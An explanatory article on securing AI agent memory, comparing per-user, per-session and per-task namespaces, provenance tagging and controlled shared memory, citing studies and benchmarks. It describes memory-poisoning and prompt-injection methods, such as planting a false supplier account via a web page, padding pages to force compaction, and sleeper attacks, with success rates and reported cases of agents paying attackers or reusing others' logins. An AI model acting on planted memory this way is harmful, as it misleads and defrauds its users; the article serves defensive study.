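# Namespace isolation, provenance tagging and trust levels as defences for agent memory

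## What agent memory is and how it gets contaminated

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, such as a web search, a database query or a payment, and software tools carry them out. A language model by itself keeps nothing between conversations, so developers add agent memory, which is information the agent stores and can retrieve in later steps, sessions or tasks. Memory saves users from repeating their preferences and working procedures, but it also means that false or hostile text can affect tasks that begin long after the text arrived, possibly tasks for a different person.

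Namespace isolation, provenance tagging and trust levels are defences against contamination. A namespace is a separately keyed part of a memory store that only certain users, sessions, tasks or agents can read or write. A provenance tag is metadata that records where a memory came from and for whom the agent wrote it, and is set by the system, not the model. A trust level is a rank the system gives a memory based on the channel it arrived through, regardless of its content.

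### Write, store, retrieve, act

Suppose a company's assistant serves two employees, Alice and Bob, and keeps one memory for both. While working for Alice, it reads a web page that falsely lists an attacker's bank account as a supplier's new account, and it stores the number. Weeks later, Bob asks it to pay the supplier, and it sends the money to the attacker.

The account number gets from the web page to the payment in four steps: the assistant writes it to memory, the system stores it, Bob's request causes the system to retrieve it, and the assistant calls the payment tool with it. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) define a memory system as a triple (S, W, R). S is the store, W maps the agent's context (the text the model is processing at that moment) to a change in S, and R maps a query to a subset of the entries in S. Neither function takes the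 origin of the text as an input, and Dash and colleagues find no robust mechanism for tracking it in current systems.

As part of storage, many systems run a consolidation step, in which the agent summarises or merges earlier records, or extracts facts from them, to form new memories. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) also treats forgetting and sharing between agents as separate phases. The benchmark *MemSecBench* (2026) has separate checks for the steps a bad entry must get through to do harm: whether the memory interface accepted the write, whether the entry persisted, whether a later query returned it, whether the agent adopted it and whether an outward effect followed.

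Memory comes in several forms, and the false account number could sit in any of them:

- Session context is the running history of one conversation, which normally goes when the session ends.
- Extracted facts are short statements, such as a supplier's account number, which the system looks up when a request resembles them.
- Past task records describe what the agent did before and how it turned out, so that it can repeat what worked.
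- Instruction files are plain text that the runtime (the software around the model) loads at the start of every session, with no search at all.
- Reusable skills are stored procedures, for instance "how to pay a supplier", possibly with the account number written into one of the steps.

Dash and colleagues regard stored procedures (skills) as the most damaging target because they directly govern what the agent does, while stored facts only inform its reasoning.

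### How content gets in

Users put content into memory when they tell the assistant to remember something. Much of the rest comes from untrusted sources, which are channels an outsider can write to, including web pages, emails, shared documents and some tool outputs. The model receives all of it in one sequence of tokens along with the user's request, and nothing in that sequence reliably distinguishes the user's instructions from text in a document.

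Dash and colleagues describe four routes from the model's context into long-term memory. Text in the context can explicitly tell the agent to save something, with wording such as "remember" or "from now on". A standing policy in the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) can have the agent save whatever looks relevant. When a conversation ends or grows too long for the model, the agent may condense it and save the summary, which is called compaction. Some agents also turn a completed task into a skill. The web page in Alice's session needs no explicit command, because a policy of saving relevant business facts would pick up a supplier's new bank account. An attacker can also exploit compaction by repeating a claim across several inputs, so that the summarising model treats it as important, or trigger it by padding a page until the conversation reaches its length limit.

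The agent's own summaries also introduce errors, because they change what they condense. Lin and colleagues describe tests in which a claim a user made in one session was sometimes stored with more confidence than the user had expressed. A summary can also lose the record of who owns it. *Entity-Collision* (2026) documents a memory system in which a fact extracted from one user's record had an empty owner field, which the access rules treated as "readable by all". The developers caught the defect before it affected any outside user. Security researchers use "laundering" to mean any step that makes untrusted content appear to come from a more trusted source, and a careless summary can do this.

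Contamination can also come from other agents, even when they share no memory and exchange no messages. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studies personal assistants that run independently, each with private memory. A poisoned document enters one assistant's memory, that assistant copies the hostile text into a document it writes, and a second assistant takes it in when its own user opens the file.

### Disclosure, misplaced reuse and poisoning

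Three different failures can follow, and only one of them requires an attacker.

Disclosure is a failure of confidentiality, the property that information reaches only those entitled to it. Suppose Alice's session had also left a note about a plan to drop the supplier. If the assistant mentions that note while handling Bob's payment request, it tells him something he was not entitled to know. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a research group whose agent learns one member's crystallography methods, saves them to a shared playbook, and later reveals the direction of that member's unpublished work when a colleague asks what the group is doing. Access rules prevent disclosure only if the system enforces them correctly. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examines a running system in which an agent could fetch another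 group's record by its identifier until the developers fixed the access check.

Misplaced reuse harms integrity. Memory has integrity if what the agent later relies on is still correct and carries no more authority than its source had. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital database. One user asks for a count of patients "last year" and explains that she means the past twelve months. The agent stores that interpretation. A later user asks the same question but means the calendar year, and gets a wrong answer with no sign of the error. Neither user was dishonest, and the stored rule was correct for the person who gave it. In tests built around conventions likely to cause such errors, Yang and colleagues found contamination in 57 to 71% of runs.

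Memory poisoning is also an integrity failure, but a deliberate one, in which an attacker gets hostile or false content stored so that it affects later behaviour. The supplier's false account number is an example, and it is also cross-user contamination because memory written while serving Alice harms Bob's result.

Bob's payment is also an example of a confused deputy, an older name for a program that uses one person's authority to act for another. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write files in its home directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote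 the bills. The compiler had authority from two sources and no way to specify which one to use.

Hardy traced the problem to a design in which a program learned which file to write through one mechanism and got permission to write it through another. The payment has the same flaw, although the order looks normal to the bank. The permission comes from Bob, who is authorised to pay suppliers, but the destination comes from a memory that he never saw and that a stranger in effect wrote.

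An agent can become a confused deputy without any attacker. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a shared store of 763 past logins from 99 simulated users. They tracked separately whether another user's credential reached the model, whether the agent acted with it, and whether the other user's account changed. For 84.7% of the apps that tasks required, the five retrieved notes included another user's login. Yet a DeepSeek agent used another user's login in none of 60 runs when the notes described past sessions, and in 3 of 60 when they presented the logins as facts about the current user.

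When So and colleagues instead replaced the user's own credential with a single foreign one, labelled as the user's record, each of the seven agents used it in 28 to 33 of 35 runs. This was a stress test, so it doesn't estimate how often the mistake happens in service. But Bob's request may well resemble it if the number from the web page is the only recent account stored for the supplier.

### Why poisoning outlasts a prompt injection

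In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads, and the model follows them as though they came from the user. David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia, interviewed in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026), says that an injection's effect "typically disappears" when the conversation ends, while a planted fact may come back weeks later. The attacker also has to get an injection into the model's context every time it is to work, but needs only one successful write to poison the memory. By the time Bob asks for the payment, the web page is no longer in the model's context, so a filter that inspects only what arrives during his session has nothing to find.

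*Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this pattern a Sleeper Attack and divides it into two stages. Hostile content first enters stored state without yet causing the intended harm (the planting stage), and a later, often innocent request then sets it off (the trigger stage). The paper's benchmark has 1,896 test cases and runs seven models with simulated tools. Coded rules check whether the agent made the harmful calls in the right order and with the attacker's values in the right fields.

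The attacks used three strategies. The first plants an instruction that lies dormant, the second plants an instruction that makes the agent ask the user for a missing detail and then misuse the answer, and the third corrupts a fact. Each strategy was tested against session context, a memory store and reusable skills, and against a baseline in which the whole attack had to succeed within one request. Attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the attacker's intended result.

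| Strategy | Within one request | Session context | Memory store | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant instruction | 8.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% | 39.2% |
| Instruction that asks the user for data | 0.5% | 25.7% | 31.5% | 39.0% |
| Corrupted fact | 14.1% | 68.9% | 40.7% | 58.8% |

These figures are means over the seven models, whose results varied widely. GPT-5.4 accepted a corrupted fact in 0.7% of cases within one request, 14.0% through the memory store and 51.3% through session context. Gemini 3 Flash accepted one in 68.0% of cases through the memory store.

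The bottom row concerns Bob. In a very similar case, a user asked a shop assistant to remove a discontinued product, and the agent called the correct deletion tool with a product number that the attacker had supplied. Every step was consistent with the request. The same model had stopped to ask for confirmation when the attack came within a single request.

Li and colleagues also tested whether starting a new session removes the threat. They took runs where the write had succeeded but the attack had not, opened a fresh session and sent another triggering request with no new hostile content. For corrupted facts in the memory store of Qwen3.5-Plus, cumulative attack success among successful writes rose from 60.7% to 94.3%. Over a distance of 20 interactions, attack success with corrupted facts fell from 62.7% to 40.7% when they were in session context, but only from 68.5% to 63.1% when they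 were in skills.

The benchmark excludes attacks that an agent could not complete even when directly instructed to, so its rates apply only to feasible attacks. It also relies on simulated tools, a weakness that a smaller trial partly addresses. The trial used OpenCode, a real agent framework with working file, database and web tools, and attacks using corrupted facts succeeded in 60% of cases with one model and 74% with another.

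*After the Attacker Leaves* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tests more directly what happens when the attacker is absent. The benchmark has 101 attack tasks for a personal assistant, which were run on five models. The attacker plants text once, for example in an email or web page, and has no further contact. In 36 of the tasks, the text must reach a memory file that the runtime loads into every session. In another 30, it must reach a list of scheduled jobs. By default, the runtime wakes the agent every half hour to carry out these jobs, with no user present. The remaining 35 are ordinary injections that must work at once.

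Xu and colleagues score the two stages separately:

Pr(attack succeeds) = Pr(planted) × Pr(triggered, given planted)

Planting rates varied widely across models. GPT-5.4 wrote the hostile entry into the memory file in 8.3% of tasks, and Qwen3-235B did so in 66.7%. Once an entry was planted, the second factor was usually high. It was 100% for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 over five later sessions, although so few entries were planted that these figures rest on only three and eight entries respectively. GLM-5 was lowest at 44%, because it tended to ask the user before sending anything to an unfamiliar address.

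The attack's success rate did not decline steadily over the five sessions, but this is limited evidence of permanence. The file stayed unchanged, and Xu and colleagues sent the same follow-up request each time, on a topic that matched the planted entry, so the sessions were close to five repeats of one test. They treat the trigger rates for the memory file as an upper bound, since most requests in real use would be unrelated to the entry. This objection does not apply to the scheduled jobs, which run regardless of what the user asks.

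The two studies differ on whether a delayed attack is easier than an immediate one. Li and colleagues found it much easier on average, but in the carryover benchmark the memory-file attacks never succeeded more often than the immediate ones. A good part of the gap is probably due to how readily the agents write to memory. Agents in the Sleeper Attack tests called the memory-update tool in 84.1% of runs with a dormant instruction, well above the planting rate of any model in the memory-file tasks. The software around the model matters too. When Xu and colleagues moved the memory-file tasks to a second runtime, Hermes, success rates fell for all four models they retested, though none fell to zero. The rate for Qwen3-235B dropped from 52.8% to 27.8%.

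### Where each defence acts

The main defences act at different points between Alice's web page and Bob's payment. Namespace isolation applies at storage and retrieval. The system gives each principal (an authenticated user, agent or service to which it grants rights) its own namespace, which it can divide by session and task. It stores the account number in Alice's namespace and searches only Bob's when handling his request.

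Controlled sharing keeps a common pool but checks a note when it moves from Alice's namespace into the pool, and again when Bob's request reads from the pool. Stricter checks on what the agent remembers come earlier, before a memory enters the store. Some of them compute a trust score for each memory from its content or from patterns across entries, and the system can use the score again at retrieval to rank or drop memories.

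Provenance tagging also starts at the write step, when the system records that the number came from a web page and that the agent was working for Alice. This tag must stay with the number through every summary and merge. Under a rule called taint propagation, anything derived from untrusted content is also marked untrusted.

The last check comes when the assistant calls the payment tool. A policy gate, which is ordinary code outside the model, applies fixed rules to allow the action, refuse it or ask for approval. It could hold Bob's payment because the account number came from an untrusted source, and release it only after an endorsement, such as Bob approving that exact account or the supplier confirming it by telephone.

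## The case for separate memory for each user, session and task

The argument for isolation is that a memory cannot leak or mislead the model if the system cannot retrieve it. If the system searches only Bob's memories when he requests a payment, the model never sees the false account number in Alice's namespace. This protects Bob even if the number looks plausible, the model would readily accept it, and nobody has recognised the web page as hostile.

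The alternative to separate memory is to rely on the agent's judgement about what to store and repeat. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* argues that an agent stores whatever improves its work on the task and has no mechanism for separating what is safe to share from what is sensitive for one user. A better model would only partly solve this, because whether a fact is private can depend on the person. *Who Remembers What?* (2026), a study of memory shared between users, plants private facts in the agents' working files and takes each fact's privacy label from survey responses, so the same kind of fact can be private for one user and not for another. Liu (2026) argues in *Authorization Before Context* that filtering the agent's answers comes too late, because the model has already read the memory by then.

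Separate memory can also limit the damage from poisoning. *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), treats memory poisoning as a problem of lateral movement, meaning an intruder's spread from one compromised part of a system to others. When every agent reads from one pool, a single bad write becomes input for all of them. AWS therefore advises developers to divide memory from the start and to make access across a boundary "the exception you must explicitly grant".

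### How the system builds a namespace key

A namespace key is a label that tells the store which part to read or write. It can combine a tenant (one customer organisation on a service that several organisations use), a user, an agent, a session and a task. For Bob's payment it might be:

acme / bob / payments-assistant / session-4821 / pay-supplier

Leaving a component out of the key widens the namespace. Bob's preferred currency belongs under "acme / bob", because it should be available in all his sessions, while working notes on one invoice can go under the full key.

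The user component has to come from infrastructure that has authenticated the user, such as the company's login service, and never from the model. The model reads hostile text, so if it filled in the user field, a web page containing the words "the current user is Bob" might redirect a write from Alice's session into Bob's namespace. Ordinary code can prevent this by adding the identifier itself and discarding any that the model supplies. In the test system of *Securing the Agent* (2026), for example, the tenant's identity comes from a bearer token, a credential that software sends with each request.

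Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory, a memory service for agents, builds its keys from templates such as AWS's example "/support-agent/{actorId}/preferences". When the agent makes a call, the service replaces the placeholder with the current user's identifier. A separate access policy limits which namespace prefixes the agent's role can reach, so the service refuses any namespace outside those limits, even if the agent constructs one by mistake. This policy is less effective when one role serves many users. An assistant that works for both Alice and Bob needs access to both their namespaces, so the policy would not stop it from using Alice's in place of Bob's. AWS's *Secure agent memory and state* puts unpartitioned memory at the lowest of five maturity levels and automatic division by user and session at the third.

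Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Isolated but Exposed* that Mem0, another memory product, ties each user's long-term memory to a unique identifier and lets no other user access it. They describe the same arrangement at OpenAI and Anthropic.

Separating memory fails if the system gets the identity wrong. Lum and Zhang (2026), in *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization*, found that using the requesting agent's identifier in place of the user's caused cross-user contamination when several trials ran at once. Their repaired system tries four sources in order: an identifier attached to the request, the most recently registered session, a registry of identifiers it has seen before, and finally the agent's own identifier, the same substitute that caused the contamination. Liu's system is stricter. It uses the communication channel's metadata to determine who is present,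 and if that evidence is missing or inconsistent, it retrieves only public memories, which security engineers call failing closed.

### Where the system enforces the boundary

Lin and colleagues state what any enforcement method must achieve. For every query q and principal π, retrieval R from memory M must satisfy

R(q, π, M) ⊆ {m ∈ M : π ∈ scope(m)}

where scope(m) is the set of principals currently entitled to memory m. In words, Bob's search may return only records that Bob is entitled to read. A system can enforce this by keeping separate stores, by filtering before the search, or by checking the records that the search returns. Suppose Bob's request asks for the five notes that best match "pay the supplier", and four of the best five in the company's whole memory come from Alice's work.

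With physically separate stores, Bob's search runs on an index that contains none of Alice's notes, so no mistake in ranking or filtering can return one. Code could still connect Bob's session to the wrong store, and the company has to run a store for each user. tianpan.co's *The Privacy Boundary No One Tests* (2026), an engineer's blog post, nevertheless recommends a separate index or namespace for each tenant. It warns that a misconfigured vector index, which finds text by similarity of meaning, can return another tenant's entries before a filter runs, and that any logging software between the index and the filter then receives them. Cache keys also need to include the tenant, because a cache can return one tenant's saved result to another without searching the store.

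A metadata filter keeps one store but restricts the search to records with Bob's identifier in the owner field. All five results are then notes he may read, which is why Liu's system searches its long-term summaries this way. But the filter relies on a correct owner field, so it would have let through the extracted fact in *Entity-Collision* whose empty owner field meant "readable by all".

An ownership check acts on records that the search has already returned. In the example, it drops Alice's four notes and leaves Bob with one, even if other notes of his ranked just below the cut. Because it inspects exactly what is about to enter the prompt, it can catch a mistake made anywhere earlier. A request that names a record by its identifier involves no search, so it depends entirely on this check. For such requests, the running system in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* checked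 only that the tenant matched until its developers fixed it. *memorywire* (2026), a common format for memory operations, has a fuller check. Its interface lets someone approve, reject or delete a record only if the code matches both the record's identifier and the agent that owns it. Every mismatch produces the same reply, so a person guessing identifiers cannot tell which condition failed. However, all the interface's operators share one credential, so it separates agents but not the people who manage them.

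*MemLeak* (Mudgal, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested all three methods on synthetic users: partitioning the store, filtering by ownership metadata, and checking ownership on the returned context. Lin and colleagues report that the leak arose because retrieval from a common pool returned other users' entries, and that each method could block it. They give no leak rates, so the result is evidence that any of the three can prevent this leak when it works as designed, but it does not rank them. The case for physical separation depends on how many mistakes in the surrounding code it tolerates.

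Summaries are harder to place under any of these methods. A summary of everything the company knows about a supplier may draw on notes from several people, in which case a single owner field can't describe it. Liu's system has this problem with the entity summaries in its knowledge graph, which don't record where each fact came from. The system withholds these summaries from everyone except the assistant's owner.

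### A visibility rule with a private default

Lum and Zhang move enforcement out of the agents altogether. They build on AIOS, a framework that manages agents somewhat as an operating system manages programs, and give one central layer, the kernel, control over all retrieval. Each memory records its user, the agent that owns it, its type, its sharing policy and its content. For a memory m and a requesting agent a, the rule is:

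visible(m, a) = true if owner(m) = a or policy(m) = "shared"; otherwise false

If the sharing policy is missing or malformed, the kernel treats the memory as private, so a developer who leaves a field blank may hide a useful memory but cannot expose a private one. An agent cannot bypass the rule by omitting its own filter, because the kernel applies the rule on every retrieval.

In 450 trials with every memory set to private, no agent received another agent's memory. In another 450 with profile and task memories shared, the kernel retrieved 1,798 items, and none were conversation memories, which stay private by default. These trials tested personalisation and had no attacker, so they show that the code followed its rule in ordinary use but provide little evidence of how well it would resist deliberate probing.

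The rule contains no term for the user. The kernel separates Alice from Bob earlier, when it identifies whose request it is handling. Lum and Zhang acknowledge that an agent might register itself as Bob's latest session before the real session does, and the kernel would then apply the rule to the wrong person's memories. They did not test this attack. They also state that the kernel enforces visibility but not integrity. An agent whose job is to record Bob's preferences can write a false one and mark it as shared, and the kernel will deliver it to Bob's assistant.

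Keeping each agent's memory private can also make answers less personalised. On a five-point scale for how well GPT-4o's answers used the person's profile, the shared system averaged 4.69 and a private-only system on the same underlying memory product averaged 1.05. Lum and Zhang attribute the gap to the kernel's handling of identity and the order of writes. But the answering agent in the private-only system also had no access to what the other agents had learned, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap each cause explains.

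### Separate memory for each user

Separating memory by user stops the original attack, and it would also have contained the hospital error that Yang and colleagues describe. Neither the false account number nor the stored meaning of "last year" could leave the namespace of the user whose session produced it. According to So and colleagues, the exposure of one user's login to another is a property of the store and the retriever, so partitioning can remove it whichever model reads the prompt.

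The boundary also stops attackers who have ordinary accounts. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes MINJA, an attack that plants records in an agent's memory through normal queries, without access to the store. Its developers reported that over 95% of injections and over 70% of attacks succeeded, though under idealised conditions. With a namespace for each user, an attacker's queries reach only the attacker's own memory, so they can't plant records in other people's memories or extract them. Gao and colleagues accept that isolation makes this kind of extraction impossible, but show that a malicious tool can still collect a user's private memories when the agent includes them in its requests to that tool.

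Users with separate memories lose the chance to learn from one another. If Alice phones the supplier and confirms the correct account, Bob's assistant will not find her note. *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for systems that serve several users, gives some idea of the trade-off. In a system of agents with no central coordinator, adding private and shared memory together raised task completeness by 14.2 to 24.9 percentage points, depending on how strongly the prompt stressed privacy. It also raised violations of the rules on who may see what, from 14.9–28.0% to 35.6–50.0%. However, the baseline had no memory at all, and violations were also high in the other memory configurations, so the figures support caution about memory in general more than they isolate the effect of sharing it.

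A user's identifier can also be too coarse. Suppose Bob tells the assistant in a private chat that he may resign, and later asks it a question in a group chat with Alice. Both conversations carry his identifier, so a filter on that identifier would allow the first to surface in the second. Liu instead labels each memory with its audience, meaning everyone present when the system recorded it. The system admits a memory F to a conversation only if

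V ⊆ Aud(F)

where V is the set of people in the conversation now and Aud(F) is the memory's audience. The resignation has the audience {Bob}, and the group {Alice, Bob} is not a subset of it, so the memory stays out. A fact from the group chat can still reach Bob when he is alone.

Liu tested the rule in 79 synthetic scenarios, and no forbidden fact entered the prompt. Liu says this result follows from how the rule is constructed and does not measure resistance to attack. The rule blocks more than it needs to. If Alice and Bob each tell the assistant the same thing separately, it will not combine the two audiences and mention the fact to both, because inferring what people already know would mean judging content again. Planted text cannot reach anyone outside the audience it arrived with, but it can still mislead people in that audience.

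### Separate memory for each session

Separation by session divides one user's memory so that one session cannot retrieve what another stored. Suppose Bob's assistant reads a hostile page on Monday, and the system discards that session's memory or keeps it under the session's own key. When Bob asks for a payment in a new session on Thursday, the assistant cannot retrieve anything from the page. The attacker has to reach Bob again in the session where he pays. This removes the delay between planting and effect that makes a planted memory harder to trace than a prompt injection.

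Separating memory by session also removes most of the reason for having it. Bob would have to repeat his preferences and his suppliers' details every time. Products therefore keep some memory that outlasts the session. AWS's preferences template, for example, has a placeholder for the user but none for the session. Anything hostile that reaches this memory carries over into every later session that uses it. The memory file in the carryover tests by Xu and colleagues persisted between sessions in this way.

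Idan Habler, a security researcher at Cisco interviewed in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), describes MemoryTrap, a method of compromising the memory of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The attacker's content reached persistent memory and other instructions that the agent trusted, where it could shape the agent's later behaviour. Anthropic has since fixed the vulnerability. Habler warns that one poisoned object can spread to other sessions, other users and subagents, which are helper agents that the main agent starts for part of a job.

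How much session separation protects Bob therefore depends on what the system promotes from a session into the lasting layer. If it promotes only his stated preferences, the web page has a narrow route into that layer. A system that summarises every session into a permanent profile keeps little separation between sessions, however its keys are structured.

### Separate memory for each task

An agent can use accurate memories of the right user in the wrong context. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, tested 18 language models on cases where memories from one area of a user's life were out of place in another, and found a median failure rate of 53%. Separating memory by user does not prevent this, because all the memories belong to the person asking.

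*Mitigating Unintended Memory Use in LLMs via Structured Memory* tested dividing one user's memories by subject on the same benchmark. Fixed divisions reduced leakage between subjects in six of seven models, and divisions adapted to the memories reduced it in all seven. The experiment rearranged the memories without changing their content or the model. It supports the idea that boundaries between tasks help, but it is only indirect evidence for namespaces enforced by access rules.

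When Bob's assistant reads a web page while researching suppliers, separate memory keeps its notes on that page under the research task, and the payment task does not search them. But the payment may need something the research legitimately found, such as a new contact or an agreed discount, and someone then has to copy it over. If Bob also copies a fraudulent account number that came from the page, the separation does not protect the payment.

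The current task is also harder to verify than the user's identity. A login identifies Bob, but it doesn't show whether he has moved from research to payment halfway through a conversation. If the model determines which task is under way, hostile text can influence that choice and therefore which namespace is used. Software can set the task reliably when work starts from a payment form or a scheduled job, so task separation suits fixed workflows better than open conversation.

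### When the victim reads the page

Suppose that Bob, not Alice, asks the assistant to look up the supplier, and the assistant opens the attacker's page. It stores the false account number in Bob's namespace, under his correctly authenticated identity. A month later, Bob asks it to pay the supplier. A separate store for Bob returns the false number because it was saved there, and a metadata filter or an ownership check lets it through because Bob owns the record.

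TechRadar reports a scenario of this kind from the security company Forcepoint, in which no information passes between users. An assistant reads a page about travel disruption that contains hidden text naming a fictitious "official" booking provider. The assistant saves the claim as a fact about the user's organisation. When the user's flight is cancelled a month later, the assistant recommends that provider.

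AWS's guidance adds integrity checks to isolation. The system signs each record when writing it and verifies the signature when reading it. AWS says this catches poisoning attempts, and it does if someone alters a record after it is written. It doesn't catch the false account number, because the assistant wrote that itself through the normal route, so the signature is valid.

*When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) reports a similar limit for separate model calls in an experiment with simulated robots in a kitchen. One call to a language model chose the next action for every robot, with all the robots' observations in the same prompt. The researchers placed hostile instructions in the task description or in what one robot observed. One set was to break a mug and an egg, and another was to put a knife in a microwave and close the door. With the shared call, text aimed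 at one robot could affect the others.

Giving each robot its own call reduced the attack's success but, as expected, did not eliminate it, since the hostile text remains in the prompt of the robot it targets. The samples were small, with five repetitions for each attack condition and ten for each condition without an attack, and the researchers treat the numbers as rough estimates. All runs used GPT-4o-mini in a single simulated kitchen. The experiment separated prompts rather than stored memories, so it applies to memory only by analogy.

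Isolation still limits the damage when Bob reads the page, because the false account number he picked up cannot affect Alice. How much this helps depends on how the attacker reaches people. A page aimed at one employee harms one namespace, but one that ranks highly in searches for the supplier may enter the namespaces of everyone who looks the supplier up. A document that one assistant writes and another reads can also carry the text between namespaces, as *Share-Borne AI Virus* found. In those cases each employee's assistant holds its own copy of the number, so deleting Bob's copy leaves the others in place.

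## The case for shared memory with controlled access

Suppose Alice's assistant learns that the company's payment portal rejects an invoice unless the purchase order number is entered first. The lesson contains nothing private and would save Bob's assistant a failed payment, but with separate memory it stays in Alice's namespace. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls this an experience-reachability bottleneck. The case for sharing is that a company gains most from its agents if they learn from everyone's work, so the system should pool memory, with rules for what goes in and who can read it.

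Collaborative Memory, a system Rezazadeh and colleagues proposed in 2025, is an early example of shared memory with controlled access. According to *Who Remembers What?*, it separates private from shared memory and uses access policies to control who reads what. Permissions can differ between users and change over time. But a memory that a user is allowed to read may not apply to that user. For example, Bob may be allowed to know that Alice pays suppliers in euros but want to pay in dollars himself.

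### Sharing procedures but not preferences

Hu and colleagues built a system called ShareMem around this distinction. Each user has a private store of preferences and a store of experiences, which are reusable procedures with notes on which preferences to look up. A shared store holds experiences for everyone. A shared entry might be to enter the purchase order number and then look up the user's preferred currency, which for Bob is in his own store.

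An experience reaches the shared store in two steps. First, a language model compares a finished session with up to five related experiences in the user's own store, and adds, rewrites or removes entries there. If it changes anything, the model then compares those changes with related shared entries and decides separately whether to edit the shared store. In both steps, the model has instructions to replace personal values with general placeholders.

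When Bob's assistant starts a task, it receives up to ten of his preferences and up to five experiences drawn from his own store and the shared one combined. It can search for more preferences as it works, but the software around the model limits these searches to Bob's preferences, so it cannot query Alice's. The shared experiences have weaker protection because they stay free of Alice's details only if the model follows its instructions to remove them.

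Hu and colleagues compared ShareMem with the same system without the shared store, using four models. On Mind2Web, a benchmark of recorded website tasks, sharing raised the proportion of correct steps by 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points. Average success on VitaBench 2.0, which simulates personalised delivery, shopping and travel services, rose by 1.3 to 2.5 points. Scores on MemoryCode, a test of coding over many sessions, rose by 0.2 to 2.9 points on a 100-point scale.

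These modest gains shrink when the user's own assistant already knows the website. In the main Mind2Web test, no user had experience of the website being tested. Hu and colleagues then distributed the same training tasks differently among the users and repeated the test with one model, Qwen 3.6-27B. When the user's own store held experience of the right website for about half the tasks, the gain fell from 4.1 points to 1.3, and at 99% it disappeared. A new employee would therefore benefit much more than someone who pays the same supplier every month.

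The quality of the shared material also matters. The experiences in the main test came from human demonstrations. When Hu and colleagues replaced these with recordings of an agent's own attempts, including its mistakes, step success fell by 5.9 points with sharing and by 1.5 points without it, leaving the shared version only 0.3 points ahead. A company that pools its agents' unfiltered attempts may therefore gain very little.

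Another version of the system let each assistant read other users' preferences too. It reserved seven of the ten preference slots for the current user where possible, labelled the other entries with their owners, and told the model not to follow them in place of the user's own. It still scored lower on average than ShareMem for all four models on both benchmarks that involve preferences. Hu and colleagues also audited failed VitaBench tasks in which the assistant had seen other people's preferences. In 235 of 6,809 cases (3.5%), the assistant failed because it had acted on another user's preference. The rate for Gemma 4-26B on MemoryCode was 10.7%. A language model made these judgements, and a case counted only if three repeated judgements agreed, so the rates are probably conservative. They show that labelling preferences in the prompt doesn't reliably stop a model from applying one user's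 preferences to another.

### Choosing an audience for each memory

ShareMem makes an experience available either to its owner alone or to everyone. MIXUA, the system in *Who Remembers What?*, offers four scopes for a memory: one user working with one agent, one user across all agents, one agent across all users, or the whole population. For example, Bob's preferred currency should be available to every agent he uses, while advice about a mistake that one agent tends to make is useful to everyone who works with that agent.

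For a memory e, the system's rule is

Aud(e) ⊆ G(e) ∩ D(e)

where Aud(e) is the set of user-agent pairs that may read it, G(e) is the set for which it is valid, and D(e) is the set it can reach without exposing private information about the user it came from. The lesson about purchase orders can go to everyone. A confidential plan of Alice's to drop the supplier might be useful to everyone who deals with the supplier, but D(e) contains only Alice's own pairs, so the memory stays with her.

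To apply the rule, MIXUA divides the record of each session into a reusable part and a protected part, and gives them to two separate writers. Memories from the protected part can go only into the user's own stores, whatever label the writer would have chosen. The writer of shared memories never sees the protected text. A private detail can still leak if it is placed in the reusable part, so the protection depends on dividing the record correctly. After each round, an optional review of the whole store corrects audiences that are too narrow or too wide and merges duplicates.

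The researchers tested MIXUA with five synthetic users and seven agents, mainly on programming and spreadsheet tasks. They stated each user's document preferences in the first round only, then measured how often later documents followed those preferences. The table gives percentage-point gains in pass rate over agents with no memory.

| Memory | Gain overall | Gain on tasks only others had tried | Preferences kept |
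|---|---|---|---|
| Private to each user and agent | 4.3 | 1.6 | 80% |
| Private to each user | 8.8 | 3.3 | 37% |
| One store for everyone | 11.5 | 8.9 | 11% |
| MIXUA with review | 16.3 | 13.9 | 89% |

The second column of gains is the best evidence for sharing, because it covers tasks that only a different user with a different agent had tried before, so private memory had no earlier attempt to draw on. In a separate test with randomly assigned tasks, MIXUA also gained 10.1 points on tasks that nobody had attempted, compared with 5.5 for a single store shared by everyone.

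To measure leaks, the researchers planted private facts, such as a half-finished loan application, in the agents' files and then searched the memory stores for them, using about 18,000 probes for each of four versions of MIXUA. In three versions, they found no planted facts in forbidden places. In the fourth, they found four, about 0.02% of its probes, and adding the review removed them. Preferences leaked more often, with one user's preference appearing in another user's memory in 0.9% to 4.8% of probes.

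The low figure for private facts should be treated with caution because agents opened a planted file in only 11 to 26% of attempts, so many of the facts may never have reached the memory writers. The rule also allows only two audiences, one user or everyone. A procedure that only the finance team should know must either stay with Alice, where it doesn't help Bob, or go to the whole company.

### Private details inside useful facts

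*PiSAs* gives a much less favourable picture of how well agents judge what to share. Each of its 265 scenarios has a team of cooperative users sharing one system, in settings that include hospitals, universities and public administration. The benchmark labels each piece of information by whether it is appropriate for the task and which users may have it. These labels distinguish appropriateness violations, in which an agent brings unsuitable information into the task, from visibility violations, in which any information, suitable or not, reaches a user who should not have it.

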